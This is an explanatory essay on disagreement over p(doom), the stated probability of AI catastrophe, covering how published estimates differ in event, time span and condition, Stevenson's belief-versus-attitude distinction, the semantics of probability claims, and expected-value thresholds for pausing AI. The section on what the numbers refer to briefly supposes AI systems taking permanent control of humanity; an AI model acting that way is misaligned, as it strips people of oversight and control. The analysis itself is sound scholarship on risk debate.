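# Disagreement about the probability of AI catastrophe and disagreement about what to do

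## Probabilities of AI catastrophe and two kinds of disagreement

People who work on artificial intelligence use the term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Insiders had used the term for years before it reached a wide public in September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in all areas. Both posts appear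 in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

The figure entered political debate almost immediately. Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, formerly chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI. Others wanted the figure to get less attention. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, told her newsletter's readers that such figures had no data behind them and distracted from what was really going on.

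People who give very different probabilities of AI catastrophe often want different policies too. The probability a person gives may explain the policy they want, but their policy aims may also shape the probability they state, or both may come from something else, such as how much risk they will accept or which group they belong to. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude in the 1930s and 1940s, and his distinction helps to separate these possibilities. But it can help only when people are estimating the probability of the same thing, and mostly they are estimating different things.

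### What the published numbers refer to

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). A p(doom) is a probability that a person states, and it can differ from their credence. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) pointed out that people make forecasts to start conversations, win attention or build a reputation. Axios added that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

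Two people have a credal disagreement when they have different credences in the same precisely stated event. People who give different p(doom)s may not have a credal disagreement, because they may be estimating different events. The figures below come from four sources. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates from well-known researchers and executives. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduction to extinction risk, quotes older statements by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. Harford describes a project in which AI systems make the forecasts.

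| Who | When | Event | Time span and condition | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | reported September 2026 | "doom", not specified | not specified | 99.99% | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2024 | "the existential threat" | not specified | more than 50% | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | "doom", not specified | not specified | 10–20% | Scribner |
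| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | not specified | 25% | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | within a decade | more than 10% | Axios |
| Median surveyed expert | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Median surveyed expert | May–June 2026 | the same | by 2030, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | Forecasting Research Institute |
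| AI forecasting systems | reported October 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | by 2050 | under 5% | Harford |

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, gives no number and says only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton has also said that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. His figures may differ because he changed his mind, because he was answering different questions, or for some other reason. He told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

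The estimates differ most in the events they cover. As Scribner noted, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. It defines a risk as existential when humanity could never recover its potential, and includes extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI systems, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

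These categories overlap but do not nest neatly. Extinction is one kind of existential outcome, so nobody can consistently give it a higher probability than existential outcomes as a whole. But AI systems could take permanent control while leaving most people alive, which would be existential in Grey and Segerie's sense but not a catastrophe in the expert survey, which asked about deaths. Someone who expects such a takeover will give a high probability for loss of control and a low one for extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, separates the two. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to "permanently lose control of it", but he described mass death as a possibility in that case, writing that "most people could die". The mathematician Timothy Gowers avoids the problem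 in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) by saying near the start that he is talking only about extinction.

Time spans are just as easily confused. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036, while Coxon's "by the end of the decade" most naturally means about 2030. Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but, a few sentences later, described the claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", which shortens the period by six years. That difference can matter a good deal. In the survey's rapid-progress scenario, the median expert's probability rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Gowers remarks that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position. That is far more alarming than a 30% chance by 2100.

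Estimates can also depend on conditions, which speakers often leave out and readers sometimes add. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, summarised Hubinger as giving that chance "without proper safeguards", but the post that Axios quoted contains no such condition. Bensinger and colleagues do state a condition. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They maintain in the same document that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe, so reading their claim as an unconditional prediction would change its meaning.

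The survey shows how much a condition can do, because the researchers asked about two versions of the near future. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. (For 2030 the ratio is larger, 0.08% against 1%.) To get an unconditional figure, a forecaster has to weight the two by how likely each scenario is:

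P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given rapid progress) × P(rapid progress) + P(catastrophe given slow progress) × P(slow progress)

Suppose two forecasters both put the probability of catastrophe at 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slower, and ignore everything between these two scenarios. One thinks the scenarios are equally likely and arrives at 3%. The other is 90% sure of rapid progress and arrives at 4.6%. They disagree about how fast AI will improve but agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be, so arguing about alignment would not resolve their disagreement.

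Of the conditions behind a p(doom), what governments will do deserves the most suspicion. A forecaster may assume that policy stays as it is, or may average over the ways governments might respond to danger. Some of the survey's forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would reach the threshold of 10% of humanity because they expected earlier warning events to trigger protective mandates, so their low numbers depend partly on governments acting. Quoting such a number as a reason for governments to do nothing would be a mistake, but readers can't tell from a p(doom) alone whether it depends on government action.

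Matching the event, time span and condition does not remove all of the disagreement. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have caused the kind of catastrophe the survey asked about, well before 2050. To be consistent, Hubinger must therefore give the survey's event by 2050 a probability above 10%. The median expert gave it 5%, even assuming rapid progress, so the two differ by at least a factor of two about the same event. LeCun and Yampolskiy presumably differ by much more, but nobody can say by how much, since neither attached an event and a date to his view, at least as Scribner reports it.

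### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Stevenson (1908–1979) is best known for emotivism, the theory that people use moral sentences to express approval or disapproval and to influence other people's attitudes, not merely to describe things. One can accept his account of disagreement without accepting emotivism.

The account grew out of a puzzle that Stevenson discussed in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). If "good" means "desired by me", a definition he attributed to Hobbes, then one person who says "this is good" and another who says "it's not good" are each reporting their own desires. Both reports can be true, so the speakers do not contradict each other, yet they plainly disagree. Stevenson answered that moral judgments serve mainly to change people's interests, whereas older theories had treated them as reports of interests. He compared the difference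 to that between "describing a desert and irrigating it". He also observed that the same sentence can be used for either purpose. A man who tells a visiting neighbour that he is loaded down with work may be passing on news or hinting that the neighbour should leave. People can likewise state a p(doom) to inform others or to influence them.

He gave the full definitions in "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", an essay he wrote in 1941 and published in 1948. It opens the collection of Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*. Disagreement in belief occurs when one person believes something, another believes something incompatible with it, and neither is content to leave the other's belief unchallenged. Two doctors who dispute the cause of an illness disagree in this way. Disagreement in attitude occurs when one person favours a thing, another disfavours it or favours it less, and neither is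 content to let the other's attitude stand. By "attitude" Stevenson meant any psychological disposition to be for or against something, which takes in desires, preferences and approval. His short version is that opposed beliefs cannot both be true, and opposed attitudes cannot both be satisfied. (He wrote of believing a claim or believing its negation, and a credence of 0.1 is neither of these, so it takes some argument to count a clash of credences as a clash of beliefs.)

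The philosopher Michael Ridge objected to the requirement that neither party be content to leave the other alone, because two people can disagree without knowing of each other's existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* replies that Stevenson was describing the activity of having a disagreement, which is compatible with there also being a state of disagreement that nobody acts on. For AI policy the state is enough, because what matters is that the attitudes cannot both be satisfied. A mountaineer and a neighbour who prefers to stay at home can each do as they like despite their different tastes for danger, but somebody who wants the world to pause AI development and somebody who wants it to continue cannot both have their way. This form of disagreement in attitude, where people favour incompatible choices, is disagreement over action.

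Stevenson also warned against confusing disagreement in attitude with disagreement about attitudes. If one person thinks most voters will favour a tax and another thinks they won't, the two disagree only in belief about what voters want. They might both dislike the tax. Likewise, a dispute about whether the public would tolerate a pause in AI development is factual, even if it sounds political.

Stevenson's main example is a dispute about wages. A union's representative says that a company's workers ought to be paid more, and the company's representative says that they ought not. They disagree in attitude, since one favours the raise and the other opposes it. They probably also disagree about many facts, such as how much the cost of living has risen, how badly the workers are suffering, and how much the company could pay and still make a profit. Stevenson argued that the disagreement in attitude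 nevertheless determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company mentions that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant even though it is true, because it is unlikely to change anyone's mind about the raise. If the company comes to favour the raise, the union will stop arguing, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living.

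A difference between two people's p(doom) is relevant, in Stevenson's sense, to their dispute over what to do about AI only if changing one of their probabilities would be likely to change somebody's view of what to do. It might not, and then the two could argue about the number for years even though it was as irrelevant to their dispute as the wages of fifty years ago in Stevenson's example.

An example in Charles Stevenson's 1944 book *Ethics and Language* resembles the AI case because it concerns danger. John's mother worries about the dangers of football and doesn't want him to play. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. They would give the same probability of a broken leg, so their estimates wouldn't explain why they are quarrelling. John may care more about playing than his mother does, or he may mind the prospect of injury less.

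Stevenson drew three general claims from cases like these. First, disputes about what ought to be done usually contain both kinds of disagreement, as the wage dispute does. Second, a conflict of attitudes often depends on beliefs, because attitudes are often "functions of beliefs". For example, a child stops wanting to touch a live coal once it believes the coal will burn. Third, people may agree completely about the facts and still have conflicting attitudes. Stevenson said this was logically possible, and that at the start of an argument we usually do not know whether agreement on the facts would end it. He did not claim that disputes over values are generally hopeless, but he thought it excessive to hope that science would settle them all. He considered whether agreement on the facts would end a given dispute to be a matter of psychological fact.

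### The convergence test

A disagreement in attitude is rooted in belief if it would end once the parties shared their factual beliefs. This suggests a test for disputes between two people who favour incompatible choices about AI, such as pausing its development and continuing it. Their disagreement over action is rooted in belief if it would end once their credences became equal while their values stayed fixed. If it would continue, something other than belief is sustaining it.

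The test allows a person's view of a pause to change but holds constant their underlying values, such as how bad they think extinction would be compared with lesser disasters, how much they want the benefits of AI, and how much risk they tolerate in getting them. Similarly, the child's new belief about the coal removes the wish to touch it only because the child already disliked being burned.

Two people who assign the same probability to extinction but disagree about a pause may still have the same values, because their other beliefs may differ. One of them may think that a pause would merely hand the lead to a less careful developer, or that AI will soon cure diseases that kill millions. Similarly, John and his mother agree about the dangers of football, but they may disagree about how much he would enjoy it or whether his friends would drop him if he stayed home. Making p(doom) equal therefore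 tests only whether p(doom) is the source of the dispute. Testing whether any factual belief is the source requires making all the relevant credences equal, including those about what each policy would achieve.

Nobody can run this test directly, because it depends on what people would favour if their beliefs were different, so the evidence has to be indirect. A correlation between high probabilities and support for a pause would not be enough, because attitudes can also influence beliefs. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of people who would like one more beer late at night and form convenient beliefs about when the pub closes. Someone who wants AI development to continue could likewise arrive at a low p(doom), and someone who wants it stopped could arrive at a high one.

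Two episodes from September 2026 look like agreement in belief combined with disagreement in attitude, but may not be. The programmer Armin Ronacher, responding to an essay in which Amodei argued for slowing the pace of frontier AI, wrote in *P(doom)* (2026) that he felt "in strong opposition" to it, although he thought he was "on the same page with regard to all observations" and shared many of the concerns. Public debate is unlikely to offer a closer match to John and his mother. But Ronacher also wrote that he primarily worries about what AI does to people outside the companies that build it, and that he really doesn't worry about someone using the models to build a nuclear weapon. People can agree about what they have observed so far and still expect different things to happen next. He may have values that Amodei lacks, or a different forecast, and his statement of agreement doesn't show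 which.

The other case is Coxon and Hubinger themselves. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic over the danger from AI and had accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who was still an Anthropic employee (Fortune, 2026), said Coxon was correct about the danger but wrote that he believed the company was "trying its best". Perhaps they weigh the same risk differently. It seems at least as likely that they disagree about a fact, whether a worried researcher does more good inside such a company or outside it.

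## Whether a clash of credences is a clash of beliefs or of attitudes

The convergence test treats a difference in p(doom) as a difference in belief. It does not obviously count as one under Stevenson's definition, which requires two beliefs that cannot both be true. Suppose one person thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 10% and another thinks it is 50%. The first thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but doesn't rule it out, while the second believes neither that it will happen nor that it won't. Neither asserts anything about the future of AI that the other denies, and whatever happens by 2050, neither will have made a false prediction.

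Somebody who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% and somebody who puts it at 50% plainly differ about how likely it is, and they could argue about it for hours. Yet Stevenson allowed in 1944 that people who are both undecided may "neither agree nor disagree", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Read strictly, this can't be right, because it would apply to most disputes over p(doom), where few people claim to be certain either way.

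Philosophers of language have proposed two kinds of answer, mostly while trying to explain the word "probably". Yalcin (2008), in *Modality and Inquiry*, calls the first descriptivism. Descriptivists hold that a person who states a probability describes some fact, such as how confident they are or what the evidence supports, so the statement is true or false like any other. Expressivists hold that the person expresses a credence without describing it, just as somebody who says "it's raining" expresses a belief about the weather without making a claim about their own mind.

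### Describing oneself or the evidence

On the simplest descriptivist view, "there's a 10% chance" means "my credence is 10%". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote something close to this when he said that a person who puts rain at 70% is reporting that they would bet on it at odds of 7:3. On this view, someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% are each reporting on themselves. Both reports can be true, so the two people don't disagree. The same thing happens to moral disagreement if "good" means "desired by me".

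Treating credences as self-reports also gets their subject wrong. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) relays an objection from the philosopher Patrick Maher about Amy, who has a credence of 0.5 that her package was delivered. If her credence were a belief about her credence, it would be about her mind, but she is wondering about a package. Yalcin gives the example of a dog that sits by his chair at dinner because it thinks he might give it a bone. This can be a good explanation of the dog's behavior even if the dog has no beliefs about its own state of knowledge.

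Yalcin's main argument comes from what people can suppose. The request "Suppose it's raining and I don't know it" makes sense, but "Suppose it's raining and it probably isn't" doesn't. Likewise, a forecaster can suppose that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 and that their own credence in it is 5%, because that only requires imagining an unpleasant surprise. They can't suppose that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 and probably won't. If "probably" only described the speaker's credence, the second supposition should be as easy as the first.

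A more promising descriptivist view is that probability statements describe what the evidence supports. Two people who give 10% and 50% on the same evidence would then contradict each other. But people seldom have the same evidence, and the philosopher Huw Price argued in *Does 'probably' modify sense?* (1983) that no choice of evidence makes the view work. Suppose first that the statement is about the speaker's own evidence. If you tell Price that it will probably snow and he disagrees, he isn't denying that your evidence makes snow likely. He might also think it will probably snow while denying that your evidence shows it.

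Price offered a case against reading "probably" as a claim about all the evidence anybody could obtain. A surgeon tells a patient that the operation has probably succeeded, and that tests could settle the matter but are painful and expensive. The surgeon knows that the obtainable evidence would replace "probably" with a definite answer, so "probably" can't be a claim about that evidence. Yalcin adds that an intermediate body of evidence won't work either, because if it goes at all beyond what the speaker has, the speaker lacks grounds for the claim.

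The dilemma applies to p(doom). Evan Hubinger has presumably seen research inside Anthropic that outsiders haven't. If his "more than 10%" described only what his own evidence supports, an outsider who said 1% based on public evidence wouldn't be contradicting him. If it described what all the evidence anyone could gather supports, including the results of experiments nobody has run, he wouldn't be justified in stating it.

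Descriptivists can reply by appealing to Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), who in *Belief about Probability* hold that credences are beliefs about evidential probabilities and give this view an "assessment-sensitive" form. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, explains the corresponding idea in ethics. If Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says that it's permitted, she affirms and he rejects the same proposition, but whether it is true depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. If the truth of a probability claim depended similarly on the assessor's evidence, the people who give probabilities of 10% and 50% would be disputing a single proposition. Credal disagreement would then be a clash of beliefs again, but only for those willing to accept that a belief can be true as one person assesses it and false as another does.

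### Expressing a credence

Price's own solution, in his doctoral thesis *The Problem of the Single Case* (1981), was to stop treating probability statements as descriptions of facts. He proposed that they express partial beliefs in the way that assertions express full ones. Kölbel (1997), in *Expressivism and the Syntactic Uniformity of Declarative Sentences*, illustrates the proposal with a racehorse. Someone who says "Whirlwind will probably win" is partially asserting that Whirlwind will win. On this view, someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% is still talking about AI and catastrophe, and is expressing a low degree of confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

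In Yalcin's formal model of this idea, a state of belief consists of the possibilities a person leaves open, each with a number attached, and the numbers add up to one. A person's credence in an event is the sum of the numbers on the possibilities in which it happens. For example, someone might give 4% to a catastrophe after rapid AI progress, 1% to a catastrophe after slow progress and 95% to no catastrophe, which makes their p(doom) 5%. Someone who states a probability in conversation is proposing that the others adopt the same credence. Two people who agree that it is probably raining in Topeka don't have to agree on any claim about the evidence, and each may think the other's reasons are bad.

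Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, also does without ordinary propositions. The meaning of a sentence, in her theory, is a set of probability functions, where a probability function μ assigns a number to every event. If C is an AI catastrophe by 2050, the two p(doom)s correspond to these sets:

"The chance of C is 10%": {μ : μ(C) = 0.1}

"The chance of C is 50%": {μ : μ(C) = 0.5}

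No probability function belongs to both sets, so nobody can coherently have both credences. This explains the conflict without requiring a proposition that one person affirms and the other denies. It also works for vaguer statements: someone who says "more than 10%" may have exactly the same credence as someone who says "25%", because the sets for those statements overlap. But they must disagree with someone who says "5%" about the same event, because those sets do not overlap.

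Price, Yalcin and Moss differ over what a person with a credence of 0.1 believes, though none of them treats the credence as a desire. For Price, the person partly believes an ordinary proposition, that the catastrophe will happen. Moss makes the probability part of the content of the belief, according to *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, a critical reading of her later book. On her view, the people at 10% and 50% have incompatible beliefs, though not beliefs in ordinary propositions. Yalcin also builds the probability into the content. He denies that his view is a form of noncognitivism, the family of theories that includes Stevenson's account of moral judgment, because he takes the states that people express with "probably" to be states of belief.

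Expressivists face a well-known difficulty, which Kölbel sets out using an argument from the philosopher Peter Geach. Consider "If an AI catastrophe is more than 20% likely, governments should halt training." A person whose p(doom) is 1% can say this sincerely without expressing a credence above 20%. If they later become convinced that the chance is above 20%, they can infer that governments should halt training, but the inference is valid only if "more than 20% likely" means the same thing in the conditional and in their new belief. It can't if its meaning consists in expressing a high credence. Yalcin's solution is to identify the meaning with a condition that a state of mind may or may not satisfy. Someone who asserts that a catastrophe is more than 20% likely recommends a state of mind that satisfies the condition, and someone who supposes it tries out such a state. The difficulty affects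 the convergence test, which relies on conditionals like this one because two people can accept them while having very different credences.

### Disagreeing without arguing

One person can't hold two different credences in the same claim at once, but that isn't enough to show that two people who hold one each disagree. Nobody can be both asleep and awake, yet a sleeping person doesn't disagree with someone who is awake. Yalcin made his point about incompatible states to explain why a single person can't accept "it's raining and it probably isn't", and explaining disagreement between two people requires something more.

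A difference in credence might count as a disagreement because of the recommendation that comes with it. On Yalcin's account, people who state a probability are asking others to share it, whereas sleepers do not propose that everyone else go to sleep. But many people with a p(doom) never recommend it to anyone. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave their probabilities to researchers, and some of them differed even if none tried to persuade another. Ridge's objection to Stevenson, that people can disagree without any motive to change each other's minds, applies here too.

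Ridge used the name "Stevensonian" for an account of disagreement that leaves out this motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this account has been more influential than the one that includes the motive, and suggests that Stevenson probably accepted it himself. Stevenson wrote of people who are "too timid, too aloof, or too economical of their time" to take up their differences, and he still seems to have regarded them as disagreeing. He also observed that people have more motives for arguing when they need to act together. That may be why p(doom) attracts so much more argument than most forecasts, since any policy on AI will apply to people on both sides.

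If strangers can disagree in their credences, the conflict can't come from recommendations about what to do. A better explanation is that the conflict is over which credence is more accurate. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes accuracy to be the only fundamental virtue of a credence and tries to derive the norms for credences from it. UC Irvine's *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2015), an announcement of one of his talks, lists several of these norms: credences should obey the axioms of probability, change in the right way with new evidence, and match the objective chances when a person learns them.

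A common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the difference between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no catastrophe has happened by 2050, the person at 10% scores 0.01 and the person at 50% scores 0.25. If one has happened, they score 0.81 and 0.25. Either way, one of them will have been closer to the truth, even if they never heard of each other. Being asleep can't be scored for accuracy in this way, and neither can wanting AI development to continue. A person may later regret that desire, but no event would make it inaccurate.

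A single outcome is poor evidence of who was reasonable. Yalcin imagines a gangster, Fat Tony, who plants convincing evidence of his own murder. An expert who examines it says that Fat Tony "might be dead". The expert has responded properly to the evidence, although nobody who knew Fat Tony was alive would advise that opinion. Likewise, a 10% credence in catastrophe could be reasonable today even if none happens by 2050, and even though someone who knew the outcome would have a credence of 0 or 1.

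Two people with different credences may both be reasonable. Kölbel's *Faultless disagreement* describes Rob, who believes that Brazil will probably win the World Cup, and Mark, who believes that this is not so. They started from different probabilities and learned different things, and each has drawn the appropriate conclusion. Philosophers disagree about what should happen if the two pool their information. Followers of John Maynard Keynes hold that a body of evidence determines how much confidence a claim merits, so at least one of the two would have to change his credence. Subjectivists such as Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti require only that each person's credences cohere with one another. If the subjectivists are right, two reasonable people could share all the evidence about AI and still have different p(doom)s. Their disagreement would be hard to settle, but that would not make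 it a disagreement over values.

People with equal credences can also differ in how readily they would revise them. In an example from Moss, a father has seen the colour of his son's shirt on 800 days, and it was green on 500 of them. A friend has seen it on eight days, and it was green on five. Both have a credence of 0.625 that today's shirt is green, but a few more observations would change the friend's credence much more than the father's. Similarly, if two people both put p(doom) at 10%, one after years of study and the other as a first guess, their credences agree, but the same piece of news could easily make them differ.

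### Credences and the disposition to act

Some philosophers tie credence so closely to action that a disagreement in credence might seem to be a disagreement about what to do. In a 1926 essay, Ramsey described the degree of a belief as, roughly, the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. For Jeffrey, a credence is a disposition to bet. If people who put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and people who put it at 50% are disposed to act differently, perhaps they disagree in attitude after all.

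The conclusion doesn't follow, because how a belief disposes someone to act always depends on what that person wants. Yalcin presents a version of Ramsey's idea that belief is a map by which we steer, on which to have a belief is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore act in opposite ways if they want different things. Stevenson made a similar point about a chess expert who makes a weak opening move against a novice. The expert may believe that the move is strong, or may know that it is weak and want to be kind.

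Price includes the stakes when he connects "probable" with choice. Someone who thinks an event probable will normally take an action that would benefit them if it happens and harm them just as much if it doesn't. With equal stakes, the choice changes at a probability of one half. With other stakes, or other views of what counts as a benefit, the same credence can lead to a different choice.

Credences differ from the attitudes that expressivists about ethics have in mind. Simon Blackburn, like Stevenson, treats moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes. If those attitudes are desires, Tersman explains, they motivate different courses of action. A credence of 50% in catastrophe does not by itself motivate anything. It may lead someone who wants to protect humanity to campaign for a pause, but someone indifferent to humanity may hold the same credence and do nothing.

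Even when different credences lead people to act differently, their attitudes may not conflict. Suppose that one person gives Whirlwind a 10% chance of winning and another gives 50%, and that both care only about their expected winnings. A ticket that pays a dollar if Whirlwind wins is worth 10 cents to the first and 50 cents to the second. If the first sells it to the second for 30 cents, both get what they want, though they disagree about the horse. But if some people favour a pause in AI and others oppose it, they can't all get what they want, and their credences alone don't determine which side each person takes.

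## How one probability can support opposite decisions

To get from a credence to a decision, a person also needs a view of what is at stake. Suppose that a government must either let AI development proceed or stop it, and that stopping leaves things as they are. If AI goes well, people gain an amount b over the status quo. If it causes a catastrophe, they lose an amount L. Decision theorists usually compare such options by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of proceeding is

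(1 − p) × b − p × L

Stopping has an expected value of zero, because b and L measure changes from the status quo. Proceeding is therefore better when (1 − p) × b is larger than p × L, which rearranges to

p < b / (b + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which a person would stop. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as success would be good has a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. If they thought it 99 times as bad, their threshold would be 1%.

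Forecasting alone can't supply L. Broome (2013) made this point about climate change in *A small chance of disaster*. A small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, but people have to make a moral judgment about how bad the disaster would be to know whether it is. The size of b is also partly a moral matter, but it depends on what AI would do for people as well, so a threshold depends on both beliefs and values.

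### The risk that remains under a pause

The formula assumes that stopping removes the danger. It might not, because other developers might carry on, or the same ones might resume later with no better methods. Let q be the probability of catastrophe under a pause, and suppose for now that a pause gives up all the benefits of AI. Pausing then has an expected value of −q × L, and proceeding is better when

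(1 − p) × b > (p − q) × L

The left side is the expected benefit that a pause would give up, and the right side is the expected harm it would prevent. The harm prevented depends on p − q, the amount by which the pause lowers the risk. Suppose someone puts p at 20% and thinks a catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as success would be good. They should favour a pause that lowers the risk to 15%, but not one that lowers it only to 16%.

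If q is as high as p, a pause achieves nothing, and proceeding is better however bad a catastrophe would be. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his work on extinction risk, lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous actors or into military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more suddenly and dangerously once it ends. A pause that came too early might look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% could therefore oppose a pause if they found these outcomes likely enough.

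A pause might also postpone the benefits of AI instead of giving them up. If the person at 20% expected to lose only a tenth of the benefits through delay, a pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk below about 19.6%. If they expected to lose none, any reduction in risk would make a pause worthwhile. So a belief about how long a pause would last, or whether it would ever end, can matter more than a large change in p(doom).

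A p(doom) that averages over what governments might do doesn't show the risk if development continues (p) or the risk under a pause (q). If p is 20%, q is 2% and the two policies are equally likely, the average is 11%. A government choosing between the policies needs p and q separately, so comparing 11% with an action threshold would be a mistake.

### The convergence test with numbers

Suppose again that a pause would remove the risk entirely. Ann has a p of 20% and a threshold of 5%, so she wants to stop. Ben has a p of 0.1% and a threshold of 30%, so he wants to proceed. Her p is 200 times his, but the convergence test can't settle whether that difference explains their dispute, because the result depends on which value of p they come to share.

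| Shared probability | Ann (threshold 5%) | Ben (threshold 30%) | Dispute over action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | proceeds | proceeds | ends |
| 20% | stops | proceeds | remains |
| 50% | stops | stops | ends |

If Ben persuades Ann that the probability is 0.1%, she will want to proceed too. If Ann persuades Ben that it is 20%, he will still want to proceed, because 20% is below his threshold of 30%. Their dispute ends if they agree on a figure below 5% or above 30%, and continues if they agree on one in between.

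So it makes little sense to say that their dispute is or isn't rooted in belief without saying what probability they would come to agree on. An obvious choice is the one the full evidence would lead them to, but nobody knows yet what that is. Somebody who says that Ann and Ben "really" disagree about values is in effect predicting that the evidence would leave them somewhere between 5% and 30%, where they would still disagree about what to do. Even if they compromised, the result would depend on how they combined their two credences. The ordinary average is about 10%, so they would go on arguing. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean when estimates differ by large factors, and that would put them at 1.4%, where both would proceed.

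Coming to agree on the probability can also make people disagree about what to do. Suppose Ann had initially put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and Ben had put it at 20%. Both would have wanted to proceed. If new evidence then convinced Ann that the probability was 20%, she would want to stop, while Ben would still want to proceed.

### Growth, medicine and the value of being richer

Ann's and Ben's thresholds are invented, but economists have tried to derive realistic ones. The best-known attempt is by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He imagined a planner who adds up everyone's welfare and must decide whether to adopt an AI technology that raises the growth of consumption from 2% a year to 10%. The catch is a one-time risk, at the moment of adoption, that everybody dies. If U₀ is total welfare without the technology and U₁ is total welfare with it, the highest risk worth taking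 is

1 − U₀ / U₁

This is the same threshold as b / (b + L). Jones set the value of being dead at zero, so the loss from a catastrophe, L, is U₀, and the gain from success, b, is U₁ − U₀.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility approaches a ceiling no matter how much people consume.

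Jones also needed to know how much people value being alive. He started from American estimates that put a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. With γ at 2, his formula makes the future without AI worth about 325 years of today's average consumption for each person now alive. Growth of 10% a year raises that by only 5%, to about 342, so the planner should accept a risk of no more than 4.9%. Even infinite consumption, starting immediately, would raise the total only to 350.

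The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner should accept under different assumptions. In two of the columns, AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
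| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Medical progress makes such a difference because the ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not that of extra years of life. As Jones put it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units".

When γ is 2, the threshold is almost exactly Ann's 5% if AI brings no medical gains, and almost exactly Ben's 30% if it halves the death rate. So Ann and Ben could have identical values and differ only about whether AI will lead to much longer lives. If both put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, a good forecast of medical progress could settle their dispute, even though it would look like a dispute about values.

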